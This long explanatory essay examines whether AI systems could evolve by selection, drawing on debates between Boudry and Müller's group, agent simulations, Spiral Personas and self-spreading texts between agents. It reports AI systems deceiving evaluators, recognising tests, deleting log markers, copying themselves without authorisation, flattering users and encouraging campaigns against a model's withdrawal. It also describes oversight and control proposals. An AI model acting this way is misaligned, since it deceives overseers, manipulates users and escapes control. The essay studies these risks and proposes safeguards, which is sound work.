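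An AI that understands how people select it might also hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that this presupposes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. A Darwinian story, they add, would need each generation to be slightly more selfish than the last, without developers noticing and selecting against it. Their reply counts against Hendrycks's explanation of where selfishness comes from, but it gives little reassurance about deceptive AI, because training could produce a deceptive model in a single generation. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that people facing a catastrophe would take little comfort from learning that natural selection had not caused it.

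They do accept part of Hendrycks's conclusion. If AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing time and money, they would have gone feral, and selection could then favour the traits he fears.

### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026, draws nearly the same distinction under other names. In a breeder setting, people set the standard of fitness and control reproduction. In an ecosystem setting, selection arises from an open environment, as it did in Tierra. Viktor Müller, who studies the evolution of viruses, wrote the paper with Luc Steels, an AI researcher, and Eörs Szathmáry, the biologist who worked with Maynard Smith on heredity.

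The researchers warn that AI could become dangerous well before it matches human intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's account of the paper, points out that the rabies virus manipulates mammals without any intelligence. AI systems also use resources that people need, so one that copies itself efficiently would eventually divert some of them.

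Much of the disagreement concerns where present systems belong. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a long version of his PNAS commentary, Boudry says that Müller and colleagues think some current methods are edging towards an ecosystem, with the Darwin Gödel Machine as their main example. He answers that its agents reproduce largely according to their scores on coding tests that people chose. People did choose the tests, but the agent that deleted the markers from its logs showed that choosing a test doesn't always give people control over what it selects.

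Müller and colleagues also object that Boudry and Friederich imagine a single breeder. Users, hobbyists and competitors can all modify and copy a model whose weights are public. Even if the developer selected for docility, a social media platform may then select for engagement, and a criminal for the ability to attack. Müller and colleagues think selection by so many parties resembles ecology more than animal breeding.

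Boudry replies that breeding is still breeding when many people do it. Countless farmers and dog owners produced the old crop varieties and dog breeds, often without meaning to, and they selected for different traits because they wanted different things. A scammer who selects an AI for its skill at fraud is responsible for the result, just as a tobacco company is responsible for its cigarettes.

This argument is persuasive when each breeder's choice mainly affects that breeder. If it also affects everyone else, many people pursuing their own interests can change a population in a way none of them wants.

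### 512 users who copy their more successful peers

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated such a population. Its 512 users each had an AI assistant that played games for them. Each assistant was based on one of three language models and had one of two attitudes, Collective or Selfish. For each combination of game, model and attitude, the team asked the model for 512 strategies. The prompts used words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial" for the Collective attitude and "opportunistic" or "self-interested" for the Selfish one. The model described each strategy in words, then turned it into a short program.

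The assistants played three games of 20 rounds each. They could see only how many players had cooperated in the previous round, and they couldn't communicate.

- In the public goods game, each player keeps one point or contributes it to a pot. The game doubles the pot and divides it equally.
- In the collective risk game, everyone receives two points if at least half the players contribute, and those who don't contribute keep an extra point.
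- In the common resource game, players harvest a stock that regrows, such as a forest, and each can take a little or a lot. If everyone takes a lot in the same round when the stock is full, it is gone for good.

After each set of games, every user compared payoffs with one randomly chosen peer. User i then adopted the model and attitude of user j with probability

1/(1 + e^(−(πⱼ − πᵢ)))

where π is a user's total payoff on a scale from 0 to 1. This is only a mild preference for success. A user copies an equally successful peer half the time and a peer who did better by a tenth of the scale 52.5% of the time. Users also occasionally changed their model or attitude at random. Each simulation lasted 2,000 generations, and the team ran it 100 times for each game with groups of 4 and again with groups of 64.

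In the table, welfare is the players' total reward, where 0% is the lowest possible total and 100% the highest.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

The rules of the public goods game help explain the difference. In a group of n, a player who contributes a point gets back 2/n of it, so the player loses half a point in a group of four but 0.97 points in a group of 64. Cooperators also benefit from small groups because they are more likely to play only with each other. If half the population is Collective, one in sixteen groups of four will contain only Collective users, but a group of 64 will practically never do so.

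The results also depended on which model wrote the strategies. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrote the mildest Selfish strategies for the public goods game, and groups using only these still did well. GPT-5.4 Mini's Selfish strategies did almost as badly as possible when they played only each other. But 65% of users in groups of 64 ended up with Selfish GPT-5.4 Mini, and only 16% with Selfish Gemini. This supports Hendrycks's claim that a developer who shows restraint may lose ground to a more aggressive one.

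The simulation doesn't support Boudry's picture of AI systems acting for themselves. A Selfish assistant was loyal to its user, so Boudry could fairly call it domesticated. Its selfishness also came from its prompt, and selection only changed how common selfishness was. The simulation does show that people who each choose sensibly for themselves can select assistants that leave nearly everyone worse off. A real example may already exist. Willis and colleagues cite reports that AI companies' programs, competing to download training data, overloaded some small code-hosting websites.

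The result also depends on the rules of the model. Willis and colleagues found that it varied with how strongly users preferred success, although larger groups remained riskier. Their simulated users have no brand loyalty and can switch freely. The assistants have no reputations and can't make agreements, both of which help people sustain cooperation.

### What a breeder can see

Müller and colleagues had another reason to distrust the comparison with domestication. Animal breeders selected for traits like fur colour or milk, which don't affect whether people can control the animal, whereas developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which is largely how people have kept control of other species. Boudry countered that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose chess moves. An agent that can write code and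 send messages might use the same ability to do its job and to get around its supervisors, so selecting agents that do their jobs better could also make them better at evading supervision.

In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argued in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding can go wrong even when people stay in charge. As AI systems become more complex, evaluators will have to judge them by their outward behaviour, or phenotype, and may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

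Suppose a variant fails disastrously once in a million uses. An evaluator who tests it 10,000 times has about a 1% chance of seeing the failure. If customers then use it 100 million times a day, it fails about a hundred times a day. A test that misses the failure doesn't lower the variant's score, so selection won't remove the flaw. If the flawed variant is slightly better at its ordinary work, selection will spread the flaw.

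In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry granted that developers may soon understand only the surface of their systems, but pointed out that dog breeders worked this way for thousands of years. However, a breeder who misjudges a dog has one dangerous dog and perhaps some dangerous puppies, while a developer who misjudges a model may have the same flaw running in millions of conversations within a week. Some AI systems can also recognise when they are being tested, whereas dogs could not tell when a breeder was assessing them.

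The two sides also disagree about whether deception in language models is real. Boudry thinks the models are mostly just continuing a story. A model that reads about a rogue AI writes what a rogue AI would say, just as it writes declarations of love in a romance. That explanation fits some staged experiments, but it doesn't easily account for Højmark and colleagues' tests of o3, in which the late-stage model kept or broke its promise largely depending on what it believed the grader rewarded. Those tests don't show a drive for self-preservation, which is what Boudry mainly denies.

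Müller and colleagues cite two kinds of evidence that an ecosystem setting may be close. In some experiments, AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and in others they exploited security flaws to copy themselves without authorisation. Müller and colleagues concede that evolution did not produce this ability. A reader replying to Boudry's later essay pointed to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as a sign that the line between domesticated and feral had collapsed. But feral evolution requires more than escaping a sandbox. Copies would have to keep reproducing outside anyone's control and pass on differences that affect how well they reproduce.

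Boudry expects that some AI systems will eventually go feral, by accident or because somebody releases them. He thinks the result would resemble the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, which neither side wins for good, and notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He admits that people drove several large animals to extinction, but those animals had no clever allies, whereas we would have domesticated AI systems helping us against the feral ones. This defence works only if the domesticated systems are at least nearly as capable as the feral ones and we can trust them. If evaluators can't tell which systems are trustworthy, the defence has the same weakness as the breeding used to domesticate them.

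### Whether a deployed model has anything at stake

Boudry's more basic reason for thinking that present AI systems don't deceive in their own interest is that they have no interests. In biology, a gene has interests in a thin sense because its effects help determine how common it becomes. A moth's wing pattern can deceive birds to the benefit of the moth's genes, though neither the moth nor its genes know this. According to Boudry, a deployed language model has no such interests because its future copying doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone.

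He found support in an essay by Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, who wrote that in machine learning "selection operates on parameters, architectures, and training procedures", not on whole systems trying to survive. Drexler also pointed out that many AI products are collections of models. A program may run dozens of them for a few seconds each, and together they don't form a lasting unit.

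Drexler's description fits training, where gradient descent changes weights and no model struggles to avoid deletion. It fits deployment less well, because companies keep some whole models and retire others, and people fine-tune the ones they like. Something can also last in a system whose parts exist only briefly. In the invented company, the assistants forgot everything between jobs, but the "keep" notes persisted for weeks.

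Commercial retention gives a direct test of Boudry's claim. Suppose two assistants each have half the market, and one flatters its users while the other doesn't. At the end of the year, 90% of the flatterer's customers renew and 80% of the other's do. If the customers who leave stop using assistants altogether, the flatterer's share rises to 0.9/1.7, or about 53%, because of how it behaves.

Whether this amounts to selection over generations depends on how developers make the next version. If the flatterer's developer builds it from the flatterer's weights, or trains it on conversations that satisfied customers, the flattery will probably carry over. Flattery would then be common partly because earlier flattery kept customers, which gives it a function on the selected-effects theory. If the developer instead decides afresh how the next version should speak, the market has still rewarded flattery,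 but the next version does not inherit it.

Boudry's two essays are in tension. In the earlier one, he argues that deception harms an AI's prospects because developers retrain the model and select against deception in later releases. But if developers remove the deceptive models they catch, a model's future does depend on how successfully it deceives them. Boudry says this loop is missing, even though his argument about domestication relies on it.

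This selection gives AI systems only a small stake in the outcome. So far it has operated over few generations, developers have changed much else each time, and it doesn't require a model to represent its own survival. Boudry is more convincing when he says that present systems lack the stable, all-purpose drives of animals. But his criterion doesn't show that they have no interests in his thin sense, because whether a commercial product is copied usually does depend on how it behaves.

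### Enough generations, and good enough copies

Almost any feedback between behaviour and copying will shift a population a little, but producing something that looks designed takes far more. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that competition for limited resources is not enough. Corporations compete, die and occasionally produce offspring, but he thought they had gone through too few generations, and copied themselves too inaccurately, to evolve complex adaptations.

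For the number of generations, take a single copy of a gene that gives an advantage s in a population of size N. If chance doesn't eliminate it early, it takes over in roughly

T ≈ 2 ln(N)/s

generations. With an advantage of 3% and a population of 100,000, that is 768 generations, the figure Yudkowsky used. And this is only one gene. A complex adaptation needs many, and some become useful only after others have spread. He gave corporations at most ten generations so far.

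Low-fidelity copying also keeps the effects of selection from accumulating, because differences fade with each copy, as they did in the chains of rewritten texts. A company founded by people who left another company may share some of its habits, but if each generation keeps half of a difference, only about 6% of it survives four generations, and any earlier selection has almost no effect on the present. Genes are copied far more accurately. Boudry and Friederich cite a rate of at most one error per ten billion letters each time cells copy their DNA.

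Several of these numbers are different for software.

**Fidelity.** A computer can copy a file exactly, so h can be 1, which is higher than for DNA. Evolution then needs a source of variants other than copying errors, and Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks never identifies one. When people fine-tune a model, h is much lower. At the rate Cebrian found for the vision-language label, 19% of models would still have the label after four rounds of fine-tuning and under 2% after ten.

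**Generation time.** At two new flagship models a year, 768 generations would take 384 years, but a system that revises an agent's instructions every hour would complete them in 32 days. Hendrycks imagines AI systems modifying themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour, so that millions of generations could pass in a human lifetime. But selection can't work faster than differences in fitness appear. If a trait affects only whether customers renew a yearly contract, selection can act on it only once a year, even if the system is modified a thousand times an hour.

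A better model can win customers much faster than a 3% advantage would allow. For large advantages, the formula needs ln(1 + s) in place of s. With a 50% advantage, takeover in the same population takes about 57 generations, which is still more than 28 years of flagship models.

Yudkowsky's calculation assumes that useful changes arise by chance and spread one after another. Developers and self-revising agents can combine several improvements at once and copy them from competitors, so complex features need far fewer generations. But those features reflect the designer's aims, so they can't be credited to selection alone.

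Yudkowsky's objection therefore remains strong for the market in whole models. Ten or twenty generations of commercial competition may make flattery more common, but they are very unlikely to turn small accidental changes into a complex survival instinct. The objection is much weaker for prompts, notes, agents' instructions and self-copying programs, which can pass through hundreds of generations in a month with little loss. Anyone who claims that AI systems are evolving therefore needs to specify what is being copied and how often, because rates of copying may differ by a factor of thousands within a single product.

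### Taking away a condition

Evolution needs several conditions at once, so removing any one would stop it. Müller and colleagues would remove unsupervised copying. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want humans to keep absolute and complete central control over reproduction, because partial control selects for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

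No one can fully control a model once its weights are public, but partial control can be enough if it acts early. Suppose each copy of an escaped program would make three copies and then disappear, and defenders destroy 70% of the new ones. Each copy then leaves 0.9 surviving copies on average, and the line dies out after an average of 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten, copies in all. If one copy in 10,000 happens to have a change that defeats the defenders, a given escape has about a 0.1% chance of producing one. If the defenders destroy only 60%, each copy leaves 1.2 on average, and many lines will keep growing until a resistant variant appears, which is what Müller and colleagues fear.

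This reassurance could fail in two ways. If there were a thousand separate escapes, they would together produce about one resistant variant. And a program able to study the defences wouldn't need a lucky random change to become resistant.

Other proposals would change which variants do well without changing how they are copied. Willis and colleagues suggest reputations, communication channels and limits on what agents may do, so that assistants no longer earn more by exploiting others. Hendrycks proposes institutions that encourage cooperation, constraints on agents and careful design of their motivations.

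Regulators would also need to know which systems are able to evolve. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter responding to the PNAS paper, complain that the distinction between breeder and ecosystem settings is hard to enforce until somebody can measure it. They propose checking every agent system for five properties. The company's shared memory, which nobody would have thought to regulate, already has most of them:

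| Property to check | In the company's shared memory |
|---|---|
| The system creates copies or new instances | Assistants copy notes without asking anyone |
| Prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass on their traits | Copied notes mostly keep their wording |
| Something produces variation | Assistants paraphrase |
| Something selects among variants | Notes that ask for preservation leave more copies |
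| The system can act on its surroundings, for instance through a browser or cloud services | Assistants process invoices, but the notes spread only within the file |

Rana and Singh chose a more advanced example, an agent called Continual Harness that revises its own prompt, skills and memory, and can update its model, during a single continuous run. They would ban powerful agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision. For these agents, they would also require signatures that let developers identify and revoke each variant, independent logs of risky actions, and shutdown tests under unfamiliar conditions.

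These are mostly yes-or-no rules, and the letter gives no numerical threshold, but one could be based on the lineage records it would require developers to keep. These records would show which prompts, memories, tools and models each new version came from. An auditor could use them to calculate how many further copies an average copy produces without human approval, and a regulator could require that number to stay well below one. The auditor could also use the records to apply the Price equation to a trait that was becoming more common, such as flattery or asking to be kept.

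## A test case: chatbot personas that appear to spread through their users

In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Adele Lopez (2025) described chatbot personas that seemed to be spreading from user to user. The post started an argument that lineage records would have helped to settle, but nobody keeps such records for the text that people copy out of chatbots and post online.

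A persona is the character that a chatbot takes on in conversation. In a typical case, somebody who had been talking to ChatGPT a lot came to believe that a conscious being had awakened in it. The persona's messages dwelt on spirals, recursion and its own awareness. The user began posting them on Reddit, sometimes until the chatbot was writing almost every comment on the account. Lopez called these characters Spiral Personas and the loose religion in their writings Spiralism. Users also posted texts that could bring up similar personas elsewhere:

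- Seeds are short prompts for bringing out a persona of this sort in somebody else's chatbot.
- Spores are longer files that define one particular persona, so that a user can restore it in a new conversation or a different model.
- Manifestos are long mystical treatises. Many have the stated purpose of getting Spiralism into the training data of future models.

Lopez found almost no cases like this before January 2025, a small number over the next three months, and a sudden increase at the start of April. Activity declined in August.

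### How Lopez found her cases

Lopez read through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts and recorded 115 cases by hand. She guessed that the true number was between 2,000 and the tens of thousands. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026) gives a figure of about 10,000 at one point in 2025, but this is also her estimate, so it doesn't confirm the first one. She saw few complete conversations and relied mostly on what users chose to post.

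This is good evidence that the pattern exists and that people share seeds, but poor evidence about what such personas are usually like, because Lopez could find only those whose users posted. Suppose that 5% of personas urge their users to post, and that 40% of users post when urged but only 2% otherwise. Then about half of the personas on Reddit would be ones that urge posting.

Private chat logs avoid part of this problem. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes conversations in which chatbots encouraged users' false beliefs, several of which involve AI sentience, "emergence" and invented rituals. So these themes also come up in conversations that users did not publish as Spiralist texts. But the study covered only 19 users, according to Futurism, all of whom had experienced delusional spirals. A log of one person's chats also doesn't show whether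 a persona passed to anyone else.

### Variation, heredity and fitness

Spiral Personas clearly vary. They have different names and doctrines, and a few oppose Spiralism, though Lopez thought those were echoing their users. People also write new seeds. A reader of her post wrote one based on her examples and reported that it seemed to work on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Heredity is harder to establish. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT, and about half the time they produced a persona of the right sort. But that doesn't show that a copy resembles its own source more than it resembles other personas of that sort. Suppose one persona talks about spirals and the sea, and another about spirals and the stars. If seeds from both produce personas that talk only about spirals, the differences between the two originals were not inherited.

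Spores are more promising because they describe a particular persona. One user reported that a single text had restored the same persona in Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi, though models that reason before answering tended to drop it. This is one person's recollection of what sounds like a manic episode, so someone should check it by comparing the personas without knowing which text produced each one.

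The evidence is weakest on fitness, because Lopez couldn't count how many further personas each seed or spore led to. Another reader objected that her account treats people as black boxes. We can't predict which persona will spread unless we know what users believe and why they post.

In *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up to Lopez's post, Raymond Douglas argued that the thing being copied is a pattern of information that can exist in both people and models, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A persona might therefore express a sincere wish for friendship while the pattern behind it spreads in ways that harm users. On this view, whether a persona means well tells us little about what selection favours.

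Douglas also predicted that if selection is strong, there should be distinct strains by late 2026 suited to different routes, such as private relationships, Reddit posts and training data. Features that help a pattern spread, such as asking for continuity, should persist, while decorations such as spirals should change. He wrote that if the phenomenon still looked uniform by then, this would count against strong selection, but he allowed that there might be too few rounds of copying for strains to form if the number of users stayed small.

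### Many users of one model

The main rival explanation is that the personas are alike because their users were talking to the same model. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe how this could work. A language model first learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and later training brings out and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. If an update to the model makes a mystical character easier to bring out, thousands of users could meet that character in the same month without reading one another's posts.

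Lopez's own observations support this account. The vast majority of her cases started in ChatGPT running GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Other models could continue a persona but rarely started one. She suspected an update on 27 March 2025 had caused the rush in April. Some users were upset to find that other people had the same "insights", and thought somebody had leaked or stolen them. Lopez took this as a sign that the main themes usually arose independently.

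Similar themes appeared in another company's models. When copies of Anthropic's Claude 4 talked to each other at length, they tended to drift into talk about consciousness, a pattern that became known as a "bliss attractor". A reader of Lopez's post pointed out that Claude's training data probably predated the Spiralist boom, so the model was unlikely to have learned the themes from it. Another reader, Medeiros, tried some of the seeds and concluded that the themes come from the huge amount of human writing about mystery and mysticism, not from selection.

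Both explanations could be partly right. Suppose that a people a week meet the persona without any help from other users, and that each new case leads to R more the following week. The number of new cases then settles at

a/(1 − R)

as long as R is below 1. If a is 1,000 and R is 0.2, there are 1,250 new cases a week, of which 250 come from copying. If the developer then withdraws the model that produces the spontaneous cases, and copying through other models continues at the same rate, new cases fall to 250, then 50, then 10. If R is above 1, they keep growing without the original model.

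Withdrawing GPT-4o was therefore a rough test. A reader replying to Douglas observed that new cases seemed to stop appearing at scale after the withdrawal, which suggests that copying alone couldn't sustain them. But this is the reader's impression rather than a count of cases. The models that replaced GPT-4o may also have been harder to seed, in which case R could have been above 1 while GPT-4o was available and below 1 afterwards.

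### What would show copying

If a persona can move to a model from another company, shared weights can't be the whole explanation, but models from different companies are trained on much of the same text. Lopez noticed that many personas used the word "ache" for the lack of any continuity after a chat ends, and wondered whether they had each arrived at it independently. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026), a reply on a personal blog, points out that the models had been trained on overlapping collections of text, and that those trained since April 2025 may have been trained on Spiralist posts as well.

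It proposes two tests. Researchers could ask models from before the boom neutral questions about what happens when a chat ends, and see whether they use the word "ache". They could also train two models that are identical except that only one has Spiralist texts in its training data. If only that model uses the word, the word came from the texts.

Spreading through training data is slow, but an earlier persona may already have done it. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes adopted a volatile, manipulative character called Sydney, and journalists wrote about it widely. *Memetic Capture* (2026) reports that people could later easily prompt other companies' models to behave like Sydney.

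*Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) provides material for studying this more carefully. Twelve models wrote 4,536 fairy tales under three conditions: with no instructions about who they were, with Microsoft's original instructions for Bing, and with a prompt evoking Sydney as later texts portray it. Researchers can compare the stories to see how much of the character a model learned from texts about it. Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026) note in *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* that extreme online discussion of AI matters partly because later models may train on it.

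Tracing changes down a line of copies would be better evidence of copying than resemblance is. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used a simple version of this method on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, by finding the earliest post on each popular theme. One phrase that agents kept using came from the site's instructions to them, so they could all repeat it without copying one another.

To study Spiral Personas, a researcher could put an odd but harmless detail into a seed, such as an invented name for a star, and look for it in later posts. Many models may arrive at spirals on their own, but they are very unlikely to invent the same name. If later users changed the name and their changes appeared only in texts derived from theirs, that would show heredity. The researcher could then count the descendants of seeds with and without some other trait to test whether that trait helped them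 spread.

### Texts that agents pass to one another

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran something close to this test with AI agents in place of people. They gave the first agent a text that promoted a belief and included instructions to pass it on. They had developed these texts by having a language model repeatedly rewrite the most successful ones. Two agents met and exchanged messages, then lost all memory of the conversation except what they had saved in files. Newly persuaded agents went on to meet others.

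Some beliefs survived ten steps down the chain nearly intact, while others changed even though the text kept spreading just as well. One call for AI rights shrank to a promise to treat the next mind as real, and a text about American dominance became a reminder that the agents depended on Linux. Breeding texts to spread without losing their message often produced instructions to copy the text word for word. Differences between the texts therefore affected both how well they spread and how accurately agents copied them.

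The bred texts also resembled Spiralist writing, often mentioning resonance, echoes and consciousness. To test whether selection caused the resemblance, the team asked the language model to write new texts for the same purposes and compared them with the bred ones.

| Theme | Newly written texts | Bred texts |
|---|---|---|
| Resonance, waves and echoes | 29% | 22% |
| Protocols | 85% | 93% |
| Consciousness and persistence | 96% | 99% |
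| Imitation technical language | 36% | 45% |
| Agents as "nodes" to bring into line | 86% | 79% |
| A coming convergence | 50% | 14% |

Breeding raised no theme by more than nine percentage points, and it made talk of a coming convergence much rarer. The themes appeared mainly because language models tend to produce them when asked for an idea that spreads. The comparison is a weak test for the consciousness theme, though, because that theme started at 96% and had little room to rise.

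Papadopoulos and colleagues also removed the themes. On average the stripped texts spread less well, especially those promoting harmful beliefs, although some texts bred without the themes also spread well. So a theme can help a text spread even if selection isn't the reason it is there, and this may be true of spirals.

These results show that chatbots can pass on a persona-like pattern through text alone, at least under favourable conditions. The agents mostly had no other work to do and could edit their own standing instructions. A short warning about self-spreading ideas made them almost immune. When agents had to communicate through a simulated social network, breeding failed to produce a text that could spread through posts alone. On the real Moltbook, the team found several attempts but no evidence of great success.

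### How GPT-4o came back

GPT-4o itself also outlasted a decision to withdraw it, and here the sequence of events is clearer:

- **Late April 2025.** OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users excessively, and reversed it within days. The company later explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.
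- **7 August 2025.** OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users grieved for it as they would for a friend or lover.
- **A few days later.** After protests, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users.
- **February 2026.** OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT again.

According to *the alignment problem is upstream of the model*, a secondary account on the Effective Altruism Forum, staff had flagged the April update as too flattering, but people who tested it came back more often and OpenAI released it anyway. Ratings and return visits both measure whether users like a model, and people can like a model that is bad for them.

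Attachment helped GPT-4o last because attached users could put pressure on the company that controlled it. They wanted their companion back and did the planning themselves, so the model didn't need a plan. Its warm replies would have had the same effect even if nothing in its weights represented the possibility of withdrawal.

Lopez was less sure that this was luck, since some personas had been asking their users to campaign for AI rights. Users also sent OpenAI's staff messages in the model's own words. But a chatbot that tends to agree with its users will help an upset user write a protest letter, just as it would help with a complaint about a landlord, so these messages don't by themselves show that the model had a plan. To test for one, researchers could tell a model in some trials that its developer was about to withdraw it, and in others that the developer was about to withdraw a different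 model. They could then see whether it encouraged protest more in the first case, including with users who hadn't raised the subject.

The protest is a real example of a trait affecting whether a model survives, but it saved one model, once, for about six months. The model that came back was the old one, not a new variant that was even better at winning people's loyalty. Survival can preserve existing traits but can't build on them, as with the company's notes when assistants only deleted them.

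The effects of selection could accumulate only if later models inherited GPT-4o's ability to attract loyalty. Whether they do depends on how the developer trains them, as with the flattering assistant that kept more of its customers.

The training that produced the April update was closer to cumulative selection than the protest was. Each adjustment built on earlier ones, so a small preference for flattering replies could add up over many adjustments. The training selected among ways of replying within one model, and OpenAI chose the reward, so it belongs to the breeder setting.

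The protest could still affect later models through their training data. Lopez warned that future models will have learned that the tactic works. A model trained on accounts of the campaign could use it as an example when planning to avoid its own withdrawal, even if it inherited none of GPT-4o's charm.
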